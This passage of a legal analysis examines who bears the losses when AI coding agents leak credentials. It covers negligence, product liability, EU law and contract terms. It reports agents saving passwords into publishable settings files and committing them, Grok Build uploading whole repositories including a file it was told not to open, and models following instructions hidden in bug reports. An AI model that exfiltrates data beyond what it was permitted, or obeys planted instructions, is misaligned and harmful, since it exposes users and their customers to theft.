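An ignored warning is a bigger problem for the client. Suppose the cloud service emails the client when the thief's charges reach $10,000, and the client does nothing while they climb to $60,000. The leak led to all of the charges, but the client could have avoided the last $50,000 by revoking the key, so a court would probably refuse or reduce that part of the claim. This argument applies only if the warning arrives in time. In the honeybucket experiment, Amazon took nine days to warn the researchers, and its warning covered only two of their 120 decoy stores.

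The firm might instead blame the cloud service for having no spending limit, but that argument affects only the $60,000 bill. The thief would have copied the data anyway, so the other $240,000 would be unchanged. Even for the bill, the missing limit is a second cause and does not excuse the credential leak. Whether the client can make the service cover part of the bill depends mostly on their contract.

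Liability is harder to assign when a thief finds a second key in the stolen data and uses it to break in somewhere else. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens for a chat agent made by Salesloft, a sales software company, and used them to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. They extracted Amazon keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens from those accounts, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes the thieves exporting large amounts of data, then sifting through it. The thief in the Together AI incident also searched the stolen prompts for keys.

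After these incidents, a court could reasonably find a second theft foreseeable. But somebody else was also careless in leaving a working key in the data, and every further theft adds another careless company. At some point a judge will decide that the original leak is too remote from the loss. If the later victims lost only money, the firm may not need to argue remoteness.

### Why courts refuse claims for money alone

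The economic loss rule often bars negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), careless workmen cut the power cable to a steel factory, which had to remove half-finished metal from its furnace. The factory recovered compensation for the damage to that metal and the profit lost on it, but not for the profit on four more batches it would have melted during the outage, because the metal for those batches was not damaged.

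Judges worry that allowing claims for purely financial loss would leave no clear limit on who could sue. If a cut cable stops production at a factory, the factory loses money, then its customers do, then their customers. In an older Pennsylvania case, factory workers sued a railroad for wages they lost when a train derailment interrupted production. The court rejected their claim, partly because it did not want to allow claims from "every person in the economic chain." A leaked key can spread losses in the same way if it gives access to an account that runs an online shop hundreds of sellers depend on.

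Courts also want to respect contracts. Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss and set their prices to match. If a judge later adds negligence damages, one side gets protection it did not pay for.

In *Dittman*, the trial judge feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" over data breaches, and the appeals court saw no need to make employers pay for better security when nothing could prevent every breach. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court overruled them and held that the source of the duty matters more than the kind of loss. If the duty exists only because of a contract, the claimant has to sue under the contract. UPMC had chosen to collect its employees' data and store it on computers connected to the internet, and it would have owed them care in doing so whatever their contracts said, so they could sue in negligence for purely financial loss. The court had to assume at that stage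 that the employees' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Inc.* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled against a group of banks that had sued a grocery chain over a data breach. Hackers had stolen the details of about 2.4 million payment cards from Schnucks. The banks that issued the cards had to refund customers and replace cards, and they estimated their losses in the tens of millions of dollars. The banks had no contract with Schnucks, but both sides had joined the card networks, whose contracts set security rules and a procedure for reimbursing banks after a breach. The networks had charged Schnucks a little over $1.5 million. Judge Hamilton concluded that courts in Illinois and Missouri would not let the banks use negligence law to collect more than those contracts gave them.

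The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the banks were businesses that had accepted the card networks' terms, while UPMC's employees had to hand over their data to keep their jobs. Part of the Illinois reasoning is now outdated, though. Hamilton relied on a 2010 state decision that found no general duty to protect personal information, but in *Flores v. Aon* (2023) an Illinois appeals court recognized one because the legislature had since required companies to take reasonable security measures.

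Like the banks, the client in the standard case has contracts with some of the companies involved, but no network makes people who leak API keys reimburse the victims. Hamilton held that the existence of a contractual remedy mattered, whatever its details. On that view, a contract that capped the firm's payment at a few thousand dollars might still keep the client from suing in negligence.

The main criticism of the rule is that it protects bargains at the expense of people who had no part in them. The client's customers did not choose the firm and have probably never heard of its agent. If they cannot sue, companies that could prevent a leak have less reason to try. Law professor Catherine Sharkey, whose work Hamilton discusses at length, argues that courts should ask whether the existing contracts already place the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, or push it onto "hapless third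 parties." Hamilton thought the card networks' contracts did the former, but that would be hard to argue for the customers in the standard case.

### The rule in California

California limits negligence claims whether or not the parties have a contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the state's Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue his bank for negligence over losses that arose from their loan contract. The client in the standard case also has a contract with the firm, so it would probably have to sue under that contract. *Dittman* might not help the client much either, because the firm would argue that it had the key only because of the contract.

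The leading case on purely financial losses between strangers is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Thousands of residents moved out during a gas leak near Los Angeles, and local businesses that lost customers could not recover their lost income from the gas company. An exception applies when the parties have a "special relationship," which usually means that the defendant's work was intended to affect the claimant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder for taking too long to renovate its premises, even though the builder's contract was with the landlord.

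The customers could compare themselves to that restaurant, since the firm was maintaining software that held their data, but they would be less certain of winning. Federal judges applying California law barred a data-breach negligence claim by Sony's customers in 2012 but allowed one by Yahoo's users in 2018. The exception would probably not apply to claims against the tool vendor or the model provider, because they sold a general product and did no work specifically for this client or its customers.

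### Recent cases over stolen credentials

The Snowflake litigation, the largest recent test, arose after thieves stole data from at least 165 companies that kept it on Snowflake's platform. According to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* page, the claimants argue that Snowflake and its corporate clients share responsibility for security. They say the clients could have prevented the breach by requiring a second proof of identity at login, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025).

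In October 2025, Judge Brian Morris let most of the claims continue, including negligence claims by parents and students from Los Angeles. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported that Snowflake also largely failed to dismiss claims by financial institutions, the plaintiffs that look most like the banks that lost in *Schnuck Markets*. Some of Snowflake's clients had already settled, including Advance Auto Parts for $10 million and Neiman Marcus for $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025).

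A California case is closer to the deploying firm's position. Movate was a contractor for PowerSchool, an education software company that lost data on nearly 50 million students and teachers in 2024. In March 2026, Judge Roger Benitez ruled that students and teachers had made an adequate negligence case against Movate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). The litigation over MOVEit, a file transfer product, is more relevant to a tool vendor. Grande (2025) reported in *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* that a Massachusetts judge let negligence claims proceed against both the product's maker and companies that used it.

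None of these orders found anyone liable. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim decides only that the claimants could win if they prove what they allege. By the summer, the court in the Salesforce litigation had not yet ruled on dismissal. Salesforce asked it in May 2026 to dismiss the customers' complaint, and the *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* page on the website of the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists a hearing for 29 October.

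People who sue in a US federal court must also show a concrete injury, which is difficult if nobody has misused their data yet. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota considered this problem in *In re Change Healthcare* (2025), after criminals used a junior employee's stolen login to take data on some 190 million patients. The court took the risk of future identity theft seriously because the data included Social Security numbers and an organized gang had stolen it. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which thieves took only card details. The customers in the standard case have already lost $100,000, so they should pass this test.

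### Statutes for people whose data a thief takes

Some statutes let people claim after a data breach without relying on negligence law. Section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code covers state residents when someone steals their unencrypted personal data because a business failed to maintain reasonable security. The data must be of a listed kind, such as an email address with its password, or a name together with a Social Security number or medical information. Each person can claim the larger of their actual losses and a fixed sum, which has been between $107 and $799 per incident since an inflation adjustment in 2025.

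Claimants can get the fixed sum without proving financial loss, but they must first give the business 30 days' notice. If the account in the standard case held the records of 1,000 Californians, the minimum would total $107,000. In the Snowflake litigation, Judge Morris allowed claims under the act that contains this section, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025).

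The section applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $26.6 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households. In the standard case, the small firm that leaked the key is probably below these thresholds, but its client may be above one. If so, the customers could sue the client, even though it is also a victim of the leak. The client can't use the section to recover its own losses, because only individual consumers can claim under it.

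In the European Union, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. They can claim from the controller, which is the company that decides how to use their data, and from a processor, which is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The client would be the controller, and the firm would probably be a processor if its work gave it access to the customers' data. If both are responsible, each is liable to the customers for the full amount, and one that pays in full can recover the other's share.

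Claimants must show that a breach of the regulation caused them actual damage, which does not have to be financial. In a 2023 case about hackers who took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. A successful hack does not prove that security was poor, but the controller has to prove that it was adequate. The controller also cannot escape liability just because hackers took the data. For the customers, a claim under the regulation is much easier than a negligence claim in California. The regulation does not cover the client's own $200,000, because it protects individuals' data and not a company's finances.

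To recover that money, the client must rely on national law, which varies. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects listed interests, including health and property, but not money alone. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss.

### The English position

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing English law applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out the view in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that English law generally needs no new rules for AI. The Taskforce's statement does not cover data protection. It does not bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the group's earlier statements.

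According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a developer or user of AI is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of it, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. The statement compares AI developers to knife makers, who are generally not liable when a criminal stabs someone. However, it describes a developer, or a company using the AI, as "highly likely" to be liable for the AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

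A leak involves both an autonomous act by the AI and a crime by the thief, but what the thief misuses is the key, not the AI, so comparing the AI to a knife used in a crime offers the firm little help. The firm is more like a house-sitter who leaves the owner's front door open. English law can hold someone responsible for a third party's crime if they created a "source of danger" or took on responsibility for preventing the crime, and the firm took on responsibility for the key by accepting it.

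That also helps the client with the economic loss rule. English courts allow negligence claims for purely financial loss when the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant. Since *Henderson v. Merrett* (1994), a claimant has usually been able to choose between contract and negligence, unless the contract rules it out. An English client could therefore sue the firm in negligence for its $200,000, while a Californian one probably couldn't. Neither client has a strong claim against the model provider. The statement predicts that the makers of general-purpose models will escape liability in most circumstances.

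The vendor's position is less clear. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that updating software to reduce a known risk could make a court more likely to find that the vendor owed a duty of care. This seems to punish vendors that add a check for leaked keys, but A&O Shearman thinks vendors will update anyway, because failing to do so makes losses more likely and could itself be careless.

English courts may also be more forgiving about proof. They can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, so a firm that deletes its agent's logs may not benefit from the missing evidence. According to the final statement, a claimant may also sometimes win by showing that the defendant materially contributed to the damage.

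### How courts divide the bill

Several parties are usually at fault for a leak, and the thief is rarely available to pay. Suppose that a programmer's careless approval caused the whole leak and that the economic loss rule does not bar the claim. A California jury assigns 50% of the fault to the thief, 30% to the firm, 15% to the client for handing over an administrator's key, and 5% to the vendor.

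California reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's own share of the fault. The client could recover 85% of its $200,000, or $170,000. The customers did nothing wrong, so they could recover their full $100,000.

The customers could also collect the full amount from the firm, because liability for financial losses in California is joint and each defendant owes the whole amount, including the thief's share. The firm can then seek contribution from the others who were liable to the customers. Courts can divide a missing party's share among those who can pay, in proportion to their fault. The firm would end up paying $60,000, the client $30,000 and the vendor $10,000. If the economic loss rule protects the vendor from the customers' claims, it generally also protects the vendor from the firm's contribution claim, and the firm and the client would have to cover the vendor's $10,000.

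California treats non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain or distress, differently. Since voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, each defendant in an injury or property case pays only its own share of these damages, a rule called several liability. If the leak had also injured the customers and a jury awarded them $40,000 for distress, the firm would owe $12,000. The thief's $20,000 share would go unpaid. Nearly all the loss in the standard case is economic, so Proposition 51 would help the firm little.

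Other jurisdictions divide damages differently. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with less than 60% of the fault usually pays only its own share, so the firm would owe the customers $30,000. Pennsylvania courts are more willing to hear the claim, as *Dittman* shows, but the customers might collect less there. In England, each defendant responsible for the same damage owes the claimant the full amount and can seek contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

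### Who can recover what in the standard case

The table shows the most promising claims for each part of the $300,000.

| Loss | Claimant | California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen use, $60,000 | Client | From the firm, probably only in contract | From the firm, in contract or negligence |
| Investigation and notices, $140,000 | Client | From the firm, probably only in contract | From the firm, in contract or negligence |
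| Customers' own losses, $100,000 | Customers | From the client under section 1798.150 if it is large enough; possibly from the firm in negligence | From the client or the firm under the UK version of Article 82 |

If the only mistake anyone can prove is the broad key, the client and the customers can expect to recover about half their actual losses from the firm. In California, the client may also owe its customers $100,000 or more on top of the $200,000 it has lost, and it can probably recover that money only if its contract with the firm allows it.

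## Whether a coding agent is a defective product

In California, people can sue the maker of a defective product even if they never bought it, and often without proving that the maker was careless. Both rules would help the client in the standard case, who has no contract with the tool vendor and has never seen its code. The client would still have to show three things, and it has a reasonable argument that the agent is a product and that it was defective, but almost none that product liability law covers the kind of loss the defect caused.

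### Is software a product?

American courts developed product liability for physical things such as power tools and cars. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, can count if their distribution and use are similar enough. Software is hard to classify because it is partly a working tool and partly information, which courts have long refused to treat as a product.

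In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a mushroom encyclopedia were not a product, even though two mushroom hunters who relied on the book needed liver transplants. The court suggested, however, that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court applied New Jersey law and held that an algorithm used to help judges decide whom to release before trial was not a product.

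The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let her product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Garcia could therefore sue over the app's failure to check users' ages, for example, without asking the court to treat a conversation as a product.

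A trial judge issued the ruling early in the case, so other courts need not follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it. Trial courts in California have disagreed on similar questions. In 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected strict product liability claims against social media companies but allowed negligence claims based on similar facts. A few weeks later, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, assessed the same kind of platforms feature by feature and let some product claims continue. California's section 1714.46, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, does not determine whether the AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would resolve that question nationally by allowing product liability claims against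 AI developers.

A feature-by-feature approach would suit a coding agent well. The way an agent stores its settings or uploads files has little to do with ideas or expression, and the vendor ships the same mechanism to every customer. The code the model writes is closer to information. Vendors could reply that they sell a service rather than a product, because customers subscribe to it, much of it runs on the vendors' own servers, and it changes every week. That argument is weaker for the parts that customers install on their own computers, including the settings file in the first example below.

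### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, such as one car out of thousands that is missing a bolt. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every copy. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

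California makes design claims easier. Under one test from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The claimant can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but courts reserve that test for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience.

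Manufacturing defects seem irrelevant to software because every copy is identical and a bug affects them all, though coding agents complicate this a little. Given the same task twice, the same agent may commit a key once and leave it out the other time. A claimant could argue that the vendor intended the agent never to publish a key, so the run that published one departed from the intended design. The vendor would answer that varied output is part of the design. The vendor probably has the better argument, since it delivered exactly the copy it meant to, and most claims will therefore allege defects in design or warnings.

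### Claude Code's saved approvals

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands. If the user selects "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in *settings.local.json* inside the project folder. The rule can be a general pattern or the exact command, including any password or key in it. Anyone who later publishes the project folder may publish the file too.

In November 2026, the software security company Apiiro reported on secrets in Claude Code's settings file. It searched public GitHub code from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file, 1,122 of which contained a total of 1,379 different secrets, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't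 Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explained that an AI reviewer also had to agree.

Older versions of the file held another 734 secrets. Apiiro's total of 2,539 also includes 426 from shared settings files, saved transcripts of agent sessions and similar places. The breakdown in InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) does not add up to this total, apparently because it counts the 1,122 files as secrets.

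Apiiro did not try any of the secrets, so nobody knows how many still worked. One company it notified did confirm that its key had still worked. The strongest examples included the owner's password for a medical-records database. Half of the repositories had exposed the file for at least 217 days. Apiiro sells security products, so it has some interest in an alarming result.

In an earlier study, the AI security company Lakera monitored about 46,500 new or updated packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, and found the settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained credentials, or about one in 13, compared with about one in 93 in Apiiro's search. The rates aren't directly comparable, partly because Lakera counted some test logins for local development, which Apiiro's rules would probably have excluded. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package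 registries* (2026) called the credentials "live", but Lakera did not report testing them.

Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes an online discussion in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to the problem. He wrote that the tool had not historically removed secrets and that his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem. He said the file was meant to stay on the user's computer and that, because Claude Code automatically sets Git, the program that tracks changes to a project, to ignore it, "the files were manually created and checked in." He recommended secret scanners and auto mode, the default setting, in which software classifies most requests so that users don't have to maintain a list of approved commands. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026)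 reports that when another commenter pointed out that auto mode can save sensitive commands too, he called it a "good catch".

The files Apiiro found may not all be the result of manual work. Claude Code adds the file to a Git ignore list, but that list applies only to one user on one computer and has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as a co-author had changed the file. The co-author listing shows that Claude took part in the commit, but not who decided to include the file.

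#### The safer alternatives

A claimant would need to identify a better design, and there are several.

| Change | How it would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Save a general pattern instead of the exact command | Leaves out a password at the end of the command | Lets the agent run more commands without asking; may still save a key at the start |
| Save the exact command outside the project folder | Publishing the folder no longer publishes the command | Approvals do not move with the folder |
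| Add the file to the project's own ignore list | Protects copies of the project on other computers | Changes a file the whole team shares; does not help if Git already tracks the settings file |
| Scan commands for secrets before saving them | Catches many keys wherever the file goes | Misses ordinary-looking passwords |

Scanning would miss some credentials. Apiiro ran two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files, and both missed the same 215. A password in the middle of a command often looks like any other word.

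Saving the command outside the project folder seems the best option, because it would not require the tool to recognize secrets or give the agent broader permissions. It also looks feasible, since Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and could confirm only for Claude Code that it saved full approved commands in a project file by default. Adding the file to the project's own ignore list would be nearly as good, and would often keep it out of npm packages too, because npm follows that list when a project has no separate one for packages.

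If saved approvals account for a tenth of the risk in the standard case, moving the file would save $600 a year per customer, far more than it would cost the vendor.

#### The user's part in the leak

Anthropic's best defense is that the user put a password in a command, approved the command permanently and then published a file with "local" in its name. Anthropic's documentation explains where the tool saves approvals. About 99% of the public copies of the file contained no secret that Apiiro could identify. Professional programmers also know that they shouldn't publish passwords, and California does not require manufacturers to warn skilled users about dangers they already know.

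However, a user who knows that passwords are sensitive may not know that a button will copy one into the project folder. Lakera noted that most programmers never open the file and that npm gives no warning when a package contains it. According to ironPeak, some AI tools encourage users to commit their settings folders so that a team can share them. Anthropic could foresee that users would publish the file by mistake, and under product liability law makers are generally expected to allow for foreseeable mistakes. If the user asked Claude Code to commit the project and it included its own settings file, the product also contributed to the leak.

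A user filed a bug report about the problem with Anthropic in August 2025, and an automated program closed it in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. Users filed three more reports, and the researchers said that Anthropic answered none of them. A plaintiff claiming failure to warn would rely heavily on this history. A warning next to the button would have been easy to add, but under the Restatement, a safer design is preferable where one is reasonably available, because people overlook warnings.

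If Anthropic changes the agent's design after a leak, a claimant may be able to use the change as evidence that the earlier design was defective. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule against using later precautions to prove negligence does not apply to strict product liability. The equivalent federal rule does cover design-defect claims, so whether a jury hears about the change could depend on whether the case is in state or federal court.

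On this evidence, the design claim is fairly strong. Anthropic could point to real carelessness by users, but in the standard case the careless user would be the firm, and the client could still claim against both the firm and Anthropic.

### Grok Build's uploads

In July 2026, a security researcher known as cereblab intercepted network traffic from version 0.2.93 of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. Besides sending text to the model, the agent was uploading whole repositories, including their history, to storage that xAI controlled. One intercepted upload contained a file that the agent had been told not to open.

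In another test, the repository contained 12 GB of files that the model never read. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the agent sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage. Ordinary use of the model cannot explain an upload about 27,800 times as large as what the model received. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that the researcher also planted a file of secrets, and that the agent sent its contents unredacted to both the model and storage.

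Users had little chance to prevent the uploads. Noqta reported that turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop them. The installation instructions did not describe them, according to Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reported that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, which is worse for the company.

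The company disabled the uploads through a change on its own servers. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), it also said it would delete the data it had collected. It then published Grok Build's source code, and The Decoder found that parts of the upload function were still there but disabled. xAI said in a statement that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected," as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. That seems to contradict the researcher's test, but the statement and the test may concern different settings, because Noqta described separate hidden controls for storing data and for training models on it.

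The case for a design defect is stronger here than with Claude Code. The obvious safer design was to send only what the task required, and xAI showed this was feasible when it switched the uploads off. The user did not publish anything and could hardly make an informed choice about a function the instructions didn't mention. A warning would have helped careful users, but it would have given them no reason to accept the uploads.

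xAI could argue in its defense that everyone expects a cloud-based coding agent to send some code to its vendor, and that users should not keep working keys in a repository's history. Storing complete sessions may also have helped it investigate faults, although Willison had seen no official explanation. These arguments do not really justify uploading files that the agent never used.

The defense is much stronger on harm. The storage was private, and the researcher's evidence does not show that a stranger obtained anything from it. Penligent's *Grok Build CLI Repository Uploads, What the Wire Capture Proved* pointed out that the evidence also does not prove that xAI trained models on customers' private code. Most users could claim only for the time they spent replacing their keys. Claude Code's design was easier to defend, but it left secrets where a thief could read them.

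### When the model provider is liable

A company that sells a part is not automatically liable for a defective product that contains it. Under the Restatement, the company is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially helped to build the part into the product and that integration created the defect. California's rule is very similar.

In both examples, this rule would protect a company that supplied only the model. Apiiro reproduced the saved commands with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed the behavior to Claude Code rather than to any particular model. Grok Build's uploads did not pass through the model. Anthropic and xAI cannot use this protection for those designs because they also built the tools.

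A model provider is more exposed to liability if the model itself writes a key into a program or follows instructions that an outsider hid in a bug report. The claimant would argue that the model was defective and point to a better model, perhaps citing the drop in Claude Code's leak rate around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The provider would answer that its general-purpose model has thousands of uses and that the vendor decided to give it access to keys and a public repository.

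*Garcia* shows how a provider could lose that argument. The family also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed AI technology and staff to Character.AI, and Judge Conway allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. A provider that sells access to a standard model has done much less than that, but one that trains a special version for a coding agent, or helps the vendor decide which commands the agent may run, comes closer to Google's alleged role.

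### Why a defect is not enough in the United States

Product liability law mostly covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself. In *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), the California Supreme Court refused to extend strict product liability to purely financial loss. The buyer of a truck that bounced violently could recover his payments and lost profits only because the maker had broken a written warranty. The economic loss rule therefore blocks the client's product claim for much the same reasons as its negligence claim.

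The thief copied the data and the client still has it, which weakens any argument by the client that the data is property and that the theft damaged it. The argument would be stronger if the thief had deleted the data, though American courts disagree about whether intangible data can suffer property damage.

The result would change if the stolen key gave access to equipment, even though the defect in the coding agent would be the same. Suppose the client's cloud account controlled the cooling in another company's warehouse, and the thief turned it off and spoiled $20,000 of food. The owner of the food could claim for the damage to its property and the profits it lost as a result.

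False statements about a product may support a separate claim for fraud. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim against a supplier that had wrongly certified that its helicopter parts met the required specifications, even though the buyer had lost only money. A customer that chose Grok Build because of a false promise about its code could try the same argument, but it would have to show that xAI knew the statement was false and that relying on it caused a loss. A client who had never heard of Grok Build could not show reliance.

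### The new European directive

The European Union has largely settled that software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 covers both installed and cloud-based software, and its introductory text mentions AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and lawyers will probably argue about which rules cover a coding agent that a customer installed before that date and has kept updating since. An update can count as a new product if it substantially changes the old one.

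Member states must pass laws to implement the directive by the same date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for this in December 2025. If a country is late, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law to match it as far as they can.

#### Defects, updates and components

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. For Claude Code, a court could ask whether people are entitled to expect that a "don't ask again" button will not copy a password into a folder that programmers often publish. For Grok Build, it could ask whether people are entitled to expect that an agent will not upload a file it was told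 not to open.

A vendor that still controls its software through updates, but fails to provide one needed for safety, cannot escape liability by proving that the product was safe when it was sold. This would matter in a case like Claude Code's, where users reported a problem more than a year before it attracted wide attention.

The maker of a component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A model built into a coding agent would probably be a component, so if a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the claimant could sue both the model provider and the agent's vendor. The model provider can defend itself by proving that the vendor's design or instructions caused the defect. That defence would be a good one against a claim about where the agent saves its settings.

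Publishing source code is unlikely to protect xAI from liability. The directive exempts free and open-source software only when the supplier develops or provides it outside a commercial activity, and Grok Build is part of a business. A thief's crime does not reduce the vendor's liability to the injured person, though that person's own carelessness can.

#### Help with evidence

Claimants often cannot tell why an AI product failed. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Someone suing over Grok Build could request records of its server-side controls, which cereblab had to infer from network traffic.

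The court must presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its connection to the harm, is likely. The vendor can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

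The Cyber Resilience Act will strengthen such claims. From 11 December 2027 it will require most products containing software to have secure default settings. A claimant who proved that a coding agent did not meet this requirement could ask a court to presume a defect, provided the directive covers the loss.

#### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals, not companies, can have a claim under the directive, although an insurer that has paid them may take over their claim. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes. They can also claim when a defect destroys or corrupts data, unless the data is used professionally.

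Under the directive's introductory text, purely financial loss and invasions of privacy do not create liability on their own. If a thief used a leaked key to delete someone's private photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them. If the thief copied and published the photographs instead, the person could claim only if they suffered a recognized psychological injury. The usual harm from a leaked credential is copying, so most victims of these leaks cannot bring a claim under the directive or benefit from its improved rules of proof.

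### The standard case under both systems

Suppose the client's key reached the public repository in Claude Code's settings file. In California, the client would have a reasonable argument that the tool was a product and a good argument that its design was defective. But the client would probably recover none of its $200,000 from the tool vendor in product liability, because nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The customers probably couldn't recover their $100,000 either, for the same reason. If the agent had used another company's model, a claim against the model provider would also fail for that reason, and probably under the component rule too.

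In the European Union, the client could not claim under the Product Liability Directive if it were a company. A customer who is a private individual could sue and might find it fairly easy to prove a defect, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss. That customer would do better to claim against the client and the firm under Article 82 of the GDPR. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also excludes purely financial loss, and software is less certain to count as a product than in the EU.

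If a thief used the same key to destroy a customer's private files, the vendor could be liable in the European Union for the cost of restoring them. The client would still have to pay the $60,000 cloud bill unless it could pass the bill on through a contract. Product liability law would not require the vendor to pay any of it, even if storing the key somewhere else would have cost the vendor very little.

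## How contract terms move the loss

Negligence and product liability law leave the client with most of the $300,000 loss, so its best hope of recovering the money is a contract claim. The client has contracts with the firm and with the cloud service that issued the key. The firm has a contract with the tool vendor, and a vendor that doesn't make its own model has one with the model provider. A company can usually claim under a contract only against the other company that signed it, so compensation from the vendor or model provider can reach the client only through a series of claims, one under each contract. Almost every contract limits how much can be claimed.

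### The bill for a thief's use

The client first receives a $60,000 cloud bill for services it never used. Amazon's standard cloud agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. Google Cloud requires customers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized use and to report it promptly, and it uses its own measuring tools to calculate their bills.

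AI services take much the same approach. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on 17 June 2025 according to the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and for the fees the account incurs. OpenAI's business agreement has an equivalent rule and gives customers 30 days from the invoice date to dispute an invoice. If a coding agent published a customer's key for one of these services, the customer would owe the full price of anything a thief used the models for.

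The liability caps in these agreements don't help the customer with such a bill. OpenAI's cap protects both sides, but it doesn't limit what the customer owes for the service. Anthropic's cap limits "damages," and a court would probably treat unpaid fees as a debt rather than damages. A prepaid account gives more protection than either contract. If the client had bought $500 of credit and turned off automatic top-ups, the thief could have spent little more than $500.

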